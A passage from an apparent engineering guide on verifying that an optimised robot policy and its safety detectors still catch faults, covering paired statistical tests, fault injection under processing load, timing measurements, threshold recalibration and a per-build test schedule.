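Both versions detect 288 faults, or 96%, but the optimised one misses nine that the reference model caught and detects nine others instead. If the missed faults are frozen cameras and the new detections are weak grips, the technician is in more danger even though the totals match. Gains and losses also largely offset each other in Rane's tests, where one 8-bit ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original model's errors and made 114 new ones.

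Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where the original and optimised versions disagree. If optimisation has done no harm overall, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either version. For example, when Wang and colleagues made a robot execute only half of each action chunk before calling the policy again, it failed 41 episodes that it had previously completed and completed 13 that it had previously failed. A fair coin would give a split at least that bad less than once in a thousand tries.

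In the table, the disagreements split evenly, so McNemar's test finds no evidence of harm. But that doesn't prove there is none, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. A non-inferiority test requires the optimised version to show that any loss is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Let b be the number of faults that only the reference model caught, c the number that only the optimised version caught, and n the number of trials. The largest plausible loss, at 95% confidence, is approximately

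(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For the table, this gives a limit of 2.3 percentage points. The optimised version therefore fails a test with a margin of two points, although it detected as many faults as the reference model. If the two detect faults equally well but continue to disagree on 6% of them, the engineer needs about 930 paired trials for an 80% chance of passing. When there are few disagreements, the formula is unreliable and the engineer should use an exact method. With no disagreements, for example, the formula gives a limit of zero.

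A margin of two or three percentage points is reasonable for task success but often too large for a safeguard. If the reference model misses 2% of hands in the arm's path, a loss of two points would double the number of missed hands. The margin for dangerous faults should be much smaller, and the engineer should investigate every fault that only the optimised model misses, regardless of the total number missed.

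Repeating one fault many times also gives less information than the same number of independent trials would. Wang and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each set of LIBERO tasks, but their test compares the ten task averages rather than treating the episodes as 500 independent results. This is sensible because runs of the same task often fail for the same reason. Similarly, 300 frozen images from one camera in one scene provide little evidence about other cameras or scenes.

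### Testing under load

Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) show in *When Delay Meets Drift* why tests need to combine faults and delays. They ran π0.5 through 4,000 simulated episodes with different camera angles and inference delays. They counted a violation when the robot pushed a bystander object more than 2 cm or pressed on something with more than 150 N.

| Camera view | No added delay | 400 ms delay | Increase |
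|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5% | 8.0% | 3.5 points |
| Rotated by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% | 37 points |

Someone who tested the delay and the camera angle separately would have expected a violation rate of about 25% for the two together, less than half the measured rate. The study used one policy, an artificial delay and no safeguards. Still, the result is a good reason to inject faults while the computer is busy.

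In these trials, the policy should run at its planned rate, with logging and every safeguard switched on. The test should last long enough for the computer to reach its working temperature, since a hot processor may slow down. Turning off monitors that exist only for testing also helps, because monitoring can slow the control loop. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's rule checks did not change the robot's actions but lengthened the loop by 17.6%.

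The engineer should report the P99 and the worst observed delay for each safeguard and for the whole path from fault to safe state. P99 alone is too lenient, because a filter running at 20 Hz with a P99 equal to its deadline can still miss 12 deadlines a minute. An hour of testing covers 72,000 control periods and gives a more useful worst case than a few hundred calls, though a longer test could still reveal a slower one. The worst observed delay, plus a margin for slower cases, must satisfy the timing condition for the fallback controller.

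### Recalibrating and repeating

The engineer should first test the optimised version with its old thresholds, to see what would happen if nobody updated them. If the safeguards' verdicts have changed, the engineer should recalibrate the thresholds and test again on runs that weren't used to choose the model or the thresholds. If the new thresholds can't restore the detection rate without adding false alarms, the engineer needs to change the optimisation.

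The fresh runs must also be selected without bias. Wan and colleagues warn that a conformal threshold loses its guarantee if people use the detector's scores to choose the later runs. An engineer who saves only the runs that raised an alarm therefore can't use them to estimate how often the detector fails to raise an alarm when it should.

### Three objections

Injected faults can be unrealistic, because real cameras often fail at difficult moments and several parts may deteriorate together. Engineers also can't use injected faults to predict how often a robot will have an accident, since that depends on how often each fault occurs in use. A run of 299 successful stops supports a miss rate below 1% only for the mixture of faults tested. However, if the arm keeps moving after a simple frozen image, there is little reason to expect it to handle a more complicated failure. Engineers can make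 the tests more realistic by replaying incidents from the robot's own logs and by combining faults.

The time required is a stronger objection. If a physical trial takes two minutes including the reset, testing 300 faults on two versions takes 20 hours. But much of the testing doesn't need an arm, and choosing inputs carefully reduces it further. Kübler and colleagues removed almost half the questions from a language-model test while keeping most of those whose results changed after optimisation. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) present sequential tests for robot policies, which let engineers check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary statistical test would produce too many false conclusions.

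Developers will also tune their systems to the tests. This can improve safety, for example by making a robot better at stopping after a camera fault, but a detector may also learn to recognise only the test itself. It might react only when two images match in every pixel, and so miss a faulty camera that keeps sending the same scene with slightly different noise. A separate team can reduce this risk by keeping some types of fault secret and changing the scenes and timing for each release. A fixed public test set is still useful for comparing versions over time.

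### What to run on every build

| Stage | Tests | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Every build | Check that all inputs exist, replay recorded frames, inject software faults and run a short timing test | The robot's model of computer, without an arm |
| Every release candidate | Run matched tasks with injected faults, an hour under load and recalibration on fresh data | The same computer connected to a simulator |
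| Before use, and after changes that affect movement, sensing or stopping | Measure stopping time and distance, and test the real cameras, clocks, brakes and response to a power cut | The physical robot |

The tests for every build can run automatically. A missing input, or a dangerous fault that was caught before but is now missed, should block the build until someone has investigated it. The tests have to run on the same kind of computer the robot uses, because a different processor can change the timing and the numerical results.

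Engineers should measure how far the real arm travels after a stop command, with the heaviest object the robot will carry and at the highest speed the optimised policy reaches. A simulator can't establish this distance because it depends on the arm's brakes, load and electronic delays. Tests of the hand filter should use a dummy hand instead of the technician's.
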